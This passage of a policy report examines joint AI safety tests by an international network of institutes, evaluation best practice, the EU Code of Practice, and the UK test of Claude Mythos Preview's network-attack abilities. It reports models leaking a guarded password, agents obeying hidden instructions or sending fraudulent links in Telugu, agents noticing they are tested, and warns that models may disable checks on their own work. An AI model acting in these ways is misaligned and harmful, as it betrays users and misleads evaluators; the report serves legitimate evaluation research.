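*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results without revealing which model was which. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, they did worse in English than in several other languages.

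The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. The Network's early summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), had singled out Telugu and Farsi, for which AI models have less training data. But the grader did worst in Japanese, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

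The grader's most common error was accepting a response because it included a warning. A model would call a request illegal or unethical and then help with it anyway. In one French example, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the grader concluded that the model had kept the secret.

In Farsi, the grader often missed refusals that came in the middle of a response. The Canadian reviewers, who handled Farsi, noticed that responses in the language tend to explain first and refuse later, perhaps because a blunt refusal seems rude. A grader that relies on English patterns of refusal will therefore undercount refusals in Farsi.

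Human reviewers also had difficulties. One Canadian reviewer judged the Cantonese responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the request was harmless there, though it might be illegal elsewhere. Institutes can agree on a method and still need to grade the same response differently because their countries have different laws.

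A model can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. In one prompt, testers told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. In French, the model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country. Its response counted as acceptable because it never mentioned space, but a better model might have decoded the question correctly and failed.

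Britain led separate cybersecurity tests. The members tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a French benchmark with about 13,000 prompts. They gave the model ten attempts at each task and ran some of the tests in Japanese or Korean to see whether the language changed its abilities. The early summary gives no scores.

Having learned from November's disagreements, the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used Inspect throughout, so that everyone could examine the same records in the same format. According to the summary, this sped up the review and saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations.

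### Agents, fraud and leaked data

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because testers have to judge a series of actions as well as a final response. In the test published in July 2025, the members gave two unnamed models a choice of simulated tools, such as email and file search, and watched what the models did. Singapore led this part, and the reviewers worked in nine languages. Kenya contributed ten tasks about fraud, some of which involved the mobile payment service M-Pesa.

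*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for Model A and 23 per cent for Model B. These rates are much lower than the February results, but the tests used different models and tasks, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to the move from chatbots to agents.

A pass could also mean several different things. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, if it ignored a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page, or if it handled a vague request safely. The Kenyan institute's results for Kiswahili show how much these situations differed:

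| Situation | Tasks per model | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| The user's request is harmless, but the agent finds a harmful hidden instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or risky | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

Model A's overall pass rate was 51 per cent because well over half of the tasks were openly harmful requests, which it handled badly. If each situation had counted equally, it would have been 61 per cent. A minister who saw only the overall figure could not tell how much it reflected the mix of tasks rather than the model. The French institute therefore recommended reporting each situation separately.

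The test was also too small to reliably detect small differences between languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way at the 95 per cent confidence level. The overall Hindi pass rate was only three points below the English one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once.

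Some larger differences are more convincing. Model A's pass rate was about 25 points lower in Telugu than in English. Both agents refused in English to impersonate a phone company's customer service and send a customer a fraudulent link, but did so when asked in Telugu, a weakness that an English-only test would miss.

In Farsi, weak technical skills sometimes made the agents look safer. The agents seemed to resist some hidden instructions better than in English, but the Canadian reviewers thought they were less able to follow them. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models become more capable. If the reviewers are right, a government should not treat a good safety score as permanent, because the model's next version could do worse.

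The AI graders were less reliable with agents than with chatbots. On average they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. In one task, the graders judged a request to transfer money from stolen accounts to be harmless.

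Human reviewers did not always agree either. They debated, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some were quick to mark a difficult case as impossible to score, while others felt they had to choose between pass and fail.

Such choices may explain some inconsistencies in the full report. Model A's pass rate in English is 57 per cent in the Canadian section on Farsi and 60 per cent in the French section, though both describe the same test. For Mandarin, the Australian team reports disagreement rates of 45 and 65 per cent for one grader, but the highest rate for that grader in the main results is 41 per cent. The main results exclude cases that humans could not score, and the Australian team mentions such cases as one reason for its high figures.

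Agents occasionally noticed that they were in a simulation. One was asked to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number. It complied and described the task as an exercise. Reviewers found at least seven such cases in English. We do not know whether the agents would have refused if the tools had seemed real, so more realistic tools would make the results more trustworthy.

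### The cybersecurity puzzles

Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests in July, while Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that small changes in a test's design can greatly affect the results. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which mattered.

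The testers gave two unnamed open models puzzles from Cybench and from InterCode, an easier collection of 79 tasks. In each puzzle, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking weak encryption. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68 per cent of InterCode and 11 per cent of Cybench, and Model F solved 57 and 8 per cent. A government could have judged the same model good or poor at hacking, depending on which benchmark it relied on.

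Most of the other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Raising the number of tokens per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. When the testers took away a tool for running Python programs, the agents often used another tool to run them. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter for one model. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39 per cent when the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, because the model tried many more approaches without making progress.

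The full report's key findings wrongly attribute this decline to Model F, and the British institute's summary repeats the error. The mistake did little harm because nobody outside the test knows which models these were, but a similar one about a named product could be serious.

The testers also found that problems with the tests caused some of the failures. In one InterCode puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An automated search found signs of technical problems in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's, though the agents might have failed some of these anyway. Such errors in a hacking test are dangerous because they can lower a model's score and make it look safer than it is.

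Average scores can have the same effect. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others. If a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. Governments worried about cyberattacks should therefore ask how likely a model is to succeed at least once in repeated attempts, as well as for its average score.

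### The American absence

The United States jointly led the November test but is not listed as a participant in the July one. Its role had already shrunk by February, when it contributed to the cybersecurity analysis but was not listed among the leaders and participants in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Politics may partly explain this decline.

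The testers in July still used American work, a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared. CAISI was also still in the Network that December, when it hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The absence of the United States limits what we can learn about the Network from the July test. Nine members ran their largest exercise without listed American participants, which suggests that they do not depend on the United States for this kind of work. But they used open models and at least one closed model whose developer they did not name, so the test does not show that they could examine an unreleased American model as easily.

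### What a government can use

A joint test can give governments comparable numbers only if the institutes have agreed on the details of how to run it. The November test is the best evidence of this, because comparing results revealed an error that Singapore might not have noticed on its own. Having a third institute also helped, because the gap between Singapore's score and the United States' would not have shown which was more likely to be wrong.

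Joint tests can also show officials how large a test's errors are. In these exercises, the choice of prompt changed a score by up to nine points, and AI graders disagreed with people in up to about two-fifths of cases. An official who has seen this will probably ask who graded the responses and be more cautious about a rule that depends on whether a model scores 79 or 81.

The members learned from one test to the next. They agreed on their prompts in February. In July, after feedback from the February test, they used two AI graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the human reviewers' main worksheet. In their own reports, the members attribute these changes to the earlier tests. This is good evidence that the joint tests influenced the institutes' testing methods, but it does not show that any government changed a policy as a result.

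Some of this might have happened without the Network. Britain and the United States had already planned a joint test, so they could have discovered the effect of prompts on their own. The language tests would have been harder for two countries to arrange alone, because they required reviewers who could judge responses in Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and several other languages at the same time and by the same rules. If the Network has changed how governments test AI, these tests are one of the more likely places to find evidence of it.

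The members did not try to judge whether any model was safe. The Network's February summary warns readers not to treat the results as showing whether a system is "unsafe or appropriate for release". The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the aim in July as better methods, "not ranking models". The reports advise testers and developers and leave governments to decide how much risk to accept.

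A minister who wanted a verdict on a model would need a different kind of test, because most of the tasks came from public benchmarks and the questions may have been in the model's training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which has built a chemistry benchmark with the American centre, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. But secret questions make it harder for other institutes to check the results, so the members would have to share the questions securely.

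Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, added that sources of variation increase as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). The July test supports her view, since tools, translations and unclear instructions all added errors unrelated to the models' safety.

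The members do not appear to have published a fourth joint test by early December 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute does not mention one in its account of the Seoul meeting in July. Because the members changed the models and most of the tasks each time, the first three tests do not show whether agents are becoming safer. Repeating the July tasks with newer models, after correcting the faulty tasks, would give governments their first joint measurement of this.

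## From agreed testing practice to national guidance and law

The joint tests taught the institutes' staff how easily a score can mislead, but other testers and the officials who write rules for them can use those lessons only if someone writes them down. Since 2024, the Network's members have agreed on three texts about how to assess or test advanced AI. The texts are not legally binding, but a ministry could copy them into its guidance, a standards body could adopt them, or a regulator could use them to interpret a law that requires up-to-date testing. So far, though, most of the borrowing we can trace has been from the members' own documents into the Network's.

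### The statement on risk assessment

The members prepared the earliest text for their launch in San Francisco. The European AI Office coordinated the work with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) explains the six qualities the members want in an assessment.

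For policy, it matters most that an assessment is actionable. The members suggest deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable, so that a result points towards particular measures. For example, a government might decide before a test that it will ask for stronger safeguards if a model completes four of the five steps in a simulated attack. It then wouldn't have to debate after the test whether four steps are enough to justify acting.

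An assessment should also be transparent, with exceptions for safety, privacy and commercial secrets. To be comprehensive, it should use several methods and connect its findings to harm that could occur once people use the system. The members want assessors to consult experts from outside computer science, repeat the assessment before and after release, and document it well enough for a third party to check it.

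The statement did not set any threshold, and individual members "retain flexibility" to adapt assessments and weigh risks against benefits in their own way. This made the statement easy to accept, but its influence is hard to detect because almost any sensible national guideline on AI risk will be consistent with it.

### Eight points of agreement

By February 2026 the members had turned from risk assessment to measurement. That month the UK AI Security Institute published a list of eight areas of consensus. The best practice document of July 2026 covers some of these in much more detail and hardly covers others.

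| Area of consensus | What evaluators should do | In the July document? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what a test is for before designing it | Yes |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the test | Yes |
| Performance suited to the purpose | Measure best-case or everyday performance, depending on the aim | Yes, with detailed advice on elicitation |
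| Quality assurance | Check for errors, for example by reading transcripts | Yes |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and its elicitation, separately | Only in passing |
| Clear headline findings | Make the main results understandable to non-specialists | No |
| Validity | State uncertainty and test under realistic conditions | Yes |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how results vary between them | No |

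The July document's lack of advice on languages is surprising after so much multilingual joint testing. An evaluator could follow all the advice in it and test a model only in English. Its limited advice on reporting results matters more for policy, because most officials will see only the report.

The February list also contains five open questions. Members had not settled whether to use risk models, how to test whole systems, what to disclose, or what evaluators should do first when money and time are short. They also disagreed about how flexible a template for test reports should be.

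Three institutes have since offered their own answers, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises. The French institute recommends starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Evaluators can then run quick, cheap tests and investigate further only if these reveal something. The Canadian institute would disclose as much as possible about aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data on chemical weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards. Singapore's institute advises building test environments that resemble the real use of the whole system.

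The French advice is probably the most useful to a government. A ministry that would approve a chatbot whether it scored 60 or 90 should spend its testing budget on something else. But the advice comes from one institute, and the Network has not adopted it.

### The best practice document

The July document covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another AI model, grades the responses. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model, and assume that these evaluators will use existing benchmarks. They chose automated evaluations because new evaluators are likely to start with them.

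Its most useful advice concerns elicitation, where testers who try many prompts and report the best score can easily overestimate a model's ability. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a field, whichever of 20 prompts the testers use. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 59 per cent by chance alone.

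The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Testers use a handful to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to try out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They should not look at the final set until they have finished adjusting the prompts and settings. The members describe these percentages as a rule of thumb.

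This method removes the bias but makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions might leave 46 for the final score. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is then about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for all 200 questions. An official who wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold may need a much larger benchmark than the testers first planned.

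Other advice deals with the kinds of errors that the joint tests revealed. Evaluators should compare an AI grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, and start with small runs to catch mistakes before a full run. They should keep full records and read some of the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. They should also look for cheating, since a model may search for the answers online or disable the checks on its own work. If a model remarks that it is being tested, evaluators should report this alongside the score.

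The members left out several kinds of evaluation:

- Agentic evaluations. The members think much of their advice also applies to agents, but refer readers elsewhere for the additional difficulties.
- Red-teaming. Testers attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses.
- Propensity evaluations. These measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, and not just whether it can.
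- Human uplift studies. Researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and without it, for instance with only an internet search.
- Expert assessments. Specialists judge whether a system can do professional work in their field.

The document also lacks advice on how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. The members say they may cover some of these subjects in future documents. Until they do, the document will help a government check whether a tester measured a model's chemistry knowledge properly, but not whether the model would help a novice make a weapon.

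### Where the content came from

The main source is an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released for comment on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's document has sections matching the first two parts but not the third.

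The Network's members refer to the American draft ten times in the main text, and take from it the principles that a test should allow comparisons, reflect real conditions and stay within budget. They also refer three times to a testing kit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the parent body of the Singaporean institute, and once to the European Union's Code of Practice.

Much of the advice on elicitation comes from the UK institute, including its own protocol for dividing the questions. The Network also uses the UK institute's term, "capability elicitation", rather than the Americans' "performance optimisation".

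The dates leave some doubt about who influenced whom. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, before the American draft appeared, so CAISI could have picked up ideas from its foreign colleagues there. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says instead that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. NIST has a reason to claim this, because CAISI is supposed to use the Network to promote American interests. But the British institute, which has no such reason, also describes the July document as building on the American draft.

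According to their bibliography, the Network's drafters consulted many of the online sources on 27 March 2026, four days before the American comment period ended. They cite only the initial American draft, so their document does not account for any later revision.

The bibliography lists 27 works but none of the reports on the three joint tests, although some of the advice closely matches what the members learned from those tests. The institutes' staff may have remembered the lessons without citing the reports. If even the Network's own drafters did not record this influence, we should not expect national officials to record it reliably.

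Because the Network's document shares advice with the American draft it came from, it is hard to tell whether later national guidance that resembles it was influenced by the Network or taken directly from that draft. Even so, the endorsement of ten Network members may persuade a cautious ministry to use foreign advice.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest known link between the Network and a legal duty. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter appeared on 10 July 2025 in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

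Developers have a practical reason to sign the Code, although signing does not prove compliance. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that developers who do not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny.

Appendix 3 contains the main rules on evaluations. Developers who sign the Code must ensure that:

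- Their tests have internal validity (the result is accurate under test conditions), external validity (it says something about behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility.
- Their elicitation at least matches what a relevant attacker could achieve, and also reflects how customers will probably use the model.
- They test whether safeguards withstand attack.
- Their testers have suitable qualifications and enough time, access and computing power. For most risks, 20 business days is an adequate period.
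- Qualified outside evaluators also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable.

The drafters mention the Network only once, in a measure on identifying risks, and not in Appendix 3. When developers list the risks that a model could pose, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or "other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". Such an initiative counts only if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose.

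This is modest evidence of influence. The Network changed at least one clause, since the drafters named it there. But if it had not existed, they might well have named the national institutes instead, with much the same effect. The clause also concerns information about risks, while the Network has mostly published advice on testing methods. And developers only have to consider the information, so they can still conclude that a risk does not apply to their model.

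The case for influence on the testing rules is weaker. The Code and the joint statement both call for reproducible assessments, thresholds and monitoring after release, but so do many other texts on AI risk, and the two share no distinctive wording. The AI Office coordinated the statement while it organised the work on the Code, so it could have brought the same ideas to both.

The timing also limits what the Network could have contributed to the Code. The first draft appeared in the week before 18 November 2024, according to The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Network launched in San Francisco after that. The drafters revised the Code for months afterwards, so they could have used the joint statement and the first two joint tests. Europeans preparing for the third test could also have passed on what they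 were learning, though its results came out a week after the final Code.

Independent experts, rather than AI Office staff, wrote the Code. There were 13 of them, and they drew on comments from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Some of the experts already knew the institutes well. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, was the lead author of the 2024 workshop report on the institutes' role in governance. The institutes' ideas could therefore have reached the Code through these experts without the Network's involvement.

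The chairs' statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also points to direct learning from Britain. They urge the AI Office to recruit technical staff as the UK institute does, with headhunters, high pay and quick decisions. They call for more international cooperation but do not mention the Network.

In July 2026, the Network's drafters cited Appendix 3 of the EU's Code for its three requirements of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The only documented borrowing of evaluation rules is therefore by the Network from the EU.

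A revision of the Code would be a better opportunity for the Network to influence it. The chairs recommend regular reviews, for instance every two years, and further guidance from the AI Office in between. On that schedule, the next version would be due in about July 2027, and its drafters could use far more material from the Network than was available in 2025.

### Texts in other member countries

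For other members, we can start by checking dates. In the table, "open" means that the timing allows for influence, but only the wording, citations or drafting history could settle whether there was any.

| Member | Text and date | Network output already available | Trace of the Network | Institute's role in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Joint statement, first two joint tests | Named once, on risk information; no distinctive shared wording | AI Office organised the process; outside experts wrote the text |
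| Republic of Korea | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | Joint statement, about a month old | Open | Open |
| Republic of Korea | Enforcement decree, January 2026 | Joint statement, three joint tests | Open | Open |
| Japan | Guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety, first edition, September 2024 | None | Excluded by the date | The institute published it |
| Singapore | Starter Kit for testing applications, version 1.0, 2026 | Joint statement, three joint tests | Open; the Network cites the kit | Its parent body co-published the kit |
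| Canada | Voluntary code on advanced generative AI, September 2023 | None | Excluded by the date | None: the institute did not exist |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption, October 2025 | Joint statement, three joint tests | Open | None as an institute: the government had not yet announced it |

The Network is more likely to have influenced the Korean decree than the Act. Legislators passed the Act soon after the Network's launch and had little time to use its work. Officials wrote the decree's detailed rules later, when Korean testers had already taken part in joint tests. But the officials finished before the Network's members published their consensus in February, so that text cannot have influenced the original decree.

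A researcher could look in national guidance for details that are unlikely to have come from outside the network. If Korean guidance required human checks of AI graders and cited the graders' error rate in Korean from a joint test as the reason, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the test influenced the guidance.

The Singaporean kit shows why citations alone can mislead. The Network's document cites the kit, so Singapore evidently influenced the Network. But Singapore also led much of the joint testing, and its officials may have used what they learned there when they wrote the kit. If so, a lesson from the Network would have reached the Network's document through the kit, but the citation would show only Singapore's influence on the Network.

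For Japan and Canada, later texts would be more informative than the early ones in the table, which are mainly useful as a baseline.

### How guidance can acquire legal force

A guideline can matter legally even if no law mentions it, because legislators often require companies to follow the "state of the art" without specifying the technical details. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This duty becomes more demanding as testing improves, without an amendment to the Act.

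Legislators have used such clauses for other technologies. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court discussed them in a case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, a regulator can ask what most practitioners accept, but the law will lag behind technical progress. A reference to the state of the art keeps the law more current, but regulators and courts have to judge disagreements between experts.

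The EU Code makes a similar distinction. It defines "best practice" as what developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, and the "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It generally requires state-of-the-art evaluations and elicitation.

The Network's best practice document therefore counts as best practice under the Code only if developers accept it, and the chairs expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The document may also not be the state of the art, because the members wrote it partly for newcomers with small budgets. A developer could follow all of its advice and still not meet the Code's requirements.

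A Network recommendation is voluntary, but it can still serve as evidence of what competent testers do. Suppose a developer uses an AI model to grade a safety test and never compares its verdicts with human ones. The Code has no specific rule on AI graders, but the AI Office could point out that the Network recommends such comparisons and ask why the developer left them out. The developer could answer that it used a better method, or that the recommendation was meant for outside evaluators. If the developer had no good answer, the recommendation would have helped the AI Office establish a breach of a legal duty.

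Two provisions of the Code make this a practical possibility. Developers must keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and show it to the AI Office on request. They must also update their risk report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because evaluation methods have materially improved. If the Network published a much better way to test agents, some developers might have to revise their reports.

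The July document is not well suited to this role. The Code singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Good tests for these risks often involve agents, attacks on safeguards or experiments with people, which the document does not cover. The guidance on agents that the members plan to write next could have much greater legal effect in Europe.

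Elsewhere, the effect depends on whether national law contains a similar clause and whether someone can enforce it.

### The route through standards bodies

Formal standards offer a clearer but slower path into law. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a national body or committee first proposes a new standard. Experts draft it and revise it until the committee agrees, and the national standards bodies then vote. ISO normally allows 18 months to three years for the whole process. If a member had immediately proposed the Network's July 2026 document as the basis for a standard, publication could have taken until mid-2029.

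The EU has a separate system of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for their duties exists.

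Europe's experience with the AI Act shows how long this can take. In 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The bodies missed the deadline. Writing tests for the most advanced models is a different task, but it would raise the same difficulties, because experts from many companies and countries would have to agree on details while the technology keeps changing.

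NIST has been trying to shorten the early stages of standards development. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which it writes with outside contributors and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing* describes an outline for a standard on testing and evaluation, and a second one planned on documenting models and datasets. The Network could use its own documents in the same way. Ten members would already have debated the wording, which might save a standards committee several months.

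They would also lose control of the text, because many countries outside the Network, including China, take part in ISO's work on AI, and companies supply many of the experts. The resulting standard might be weaker or just different. But it would have more legitimacy than a document from ten governments, and a country that had voted for it would find it harder to dismiss as someone else's policy.

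Formal standards are best suited to practices that will not change much with the next generation of models, such as stating uncertainty, keeping complete records and separating the questions used for tuning from those used for the final score. Lists of suitable benchmarks may be out of date within a year, so they belong in guidance that the institutes can quickly replace. A law could then refer to the stable standard and leave the choice of tests to current guidance.

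## When test results prompt government decisions

A worrying test result can reach a minister within a day, while a formal standard can take years to become national law. Once an institute publishes its findings about a model, governments at home or abroad can act without waiting for the Network to agree on a text. They hardly need the Network for this, because any official can read a report on the British institute's website. The Network would make a difference only if it improved the test, gave foreign officials more reason to trust it, or passed on unpublished details.

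### Triggers and justifications

A test result prompts a decision if the government would not have made that decision without the result, or not at that time. If ministers had already decided and cite the result in support, the result is only a justification. A press release may look the same in both cases, so researchers have to find out what the government was planning before the result came out.

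Suppose a central bank has scheduled a cyberattack exercise for September. In April an institute reports that a new model can break into simulated networks, and the bank moves the exercise to May. The result triggered the date change, but the bank would have held the exercise anyway. If it had kept the September date and mentioned the result in its invitations, the result would have been a justification.

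Researchers can also look at which details officials repeat. When a developer and an institute describe the same model at about the same time, an official's general warning about it could be based on either account. But a figure that only the institute measured must come from the institute, perhaps through someone who quoted it.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to trend's *Anthropic informiert über Risiken für Finanzsystem*, the company held back the model's public release because it finds and exploits software flaws that human reviewers sometimes missed for years. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could protect critical systems first.

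Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with hacking puzzles similar to those in the Network's joint tests. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The more striking result came from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

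The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of these. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the testers limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so a well-funded attacker might do better.

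In the institute's test, the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Testers had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside them, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

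Mythos Preview also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute warned that this offered little reassurance, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a newer version later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a government that had taken the first result to mean its power stations were safer would soon have had to reconsider.

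### Who used the British result

Financial authorities reacted quickly to Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to a short-notice meeting about it. In mid-April the German financial regulator, BaFin, told banks to expect newly discovered flaws they would have to fix quickly. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bafin warnt Banken vor Risiken durch neues KI-Modell* reports both reactions but does not mention the British test. BaFin's warning about such flaws also fits Anthropic's announcement better than it fits the 32-step attack.

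Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), had already reacted to the announcement by 11 April. It expected significant consequences for cybersecurity and was in contact with Anthropic, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

Other authorities soon followed. watson's *Anthropic gibt Banken Zugriff auf neue Hacker-KI* reports that American, Canadian and British officials met financial executives, several Asian regulators took their own measures, and Joachim Nagel, president of the German central bank, called for action to prevent misuse. The European Central Bank urged banks to strengthen their IT security. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to a press article quoted on the German defence blog Augen geradeaus (*Ein Programm sie zu knechten, sie alle zu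 finden…*, 2026).

The British institute had advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. Much of the official advice to banks was similar, but any competent cybersecurity agency would have said the same.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was probably the central banker most likely to have used the test. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, and *trend* reports that he suggested a meeting between Anthropic, the board, leading central bankers and finance ministries. He could have asked the British institute about the model, as other parts of the British government regularly ask it for advice, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. But he could also have acted on Anthropic's announcement alone. It is unclear whether the Bank of England,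 the UK Treasury or Parliament used the test in any decision. A briefing that contained the institute's figures and reached Bailey before he proposed the meeting would be good evidence that he used it.

The clearest citations come from people lobbying governments. A letter dated 7 May in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), credits the British institute with showing that models can "for the first time" carry out complex attacks on company networks autonomously. It mentions the 32 steps and describes AI as an offensive cyberweapon that is no longer "a scenario for the future". Bitkom cites the evaluation in its first footnote to support the claim that Mythos shows how AI affects national security. Bitkom adds that Germany is "not adequately prepared", partly because the government has too little information about what the most advanced models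 can do.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* took a less dramatic message from the same test, emphasising that the model was less effective at complex attacks than at puzzles. Institutes cannot control which of their findings people repeat, and lobbyists have little reason to repeat the caveats.

Foreign readers had few alternatives to the British test. Outside the United States, Anthropic had shared Mythos only with Britain, according to the article that Augen geradeaus quotes. The UK institute was therefore probably the only foreign government body that could check Anthropic's claims. It did not keep this advantage for the later Mythos 5.1.

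None of this shows that the Network mattered. The British institute had been testing AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, before the Network existed, and built The Last Ones itself. German authorities also responded within about a week, although Germany belongs to the Network only indirectly, through the EU. To credit the Network, we would need evidence that it gave members something the public did not have. For example, a dated memo might show that Canadian testers briefed their finance ministry before it met the banks, using unpublished details they had learned in a Network call and could not have got from Britain directly.

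### Germany's new institute

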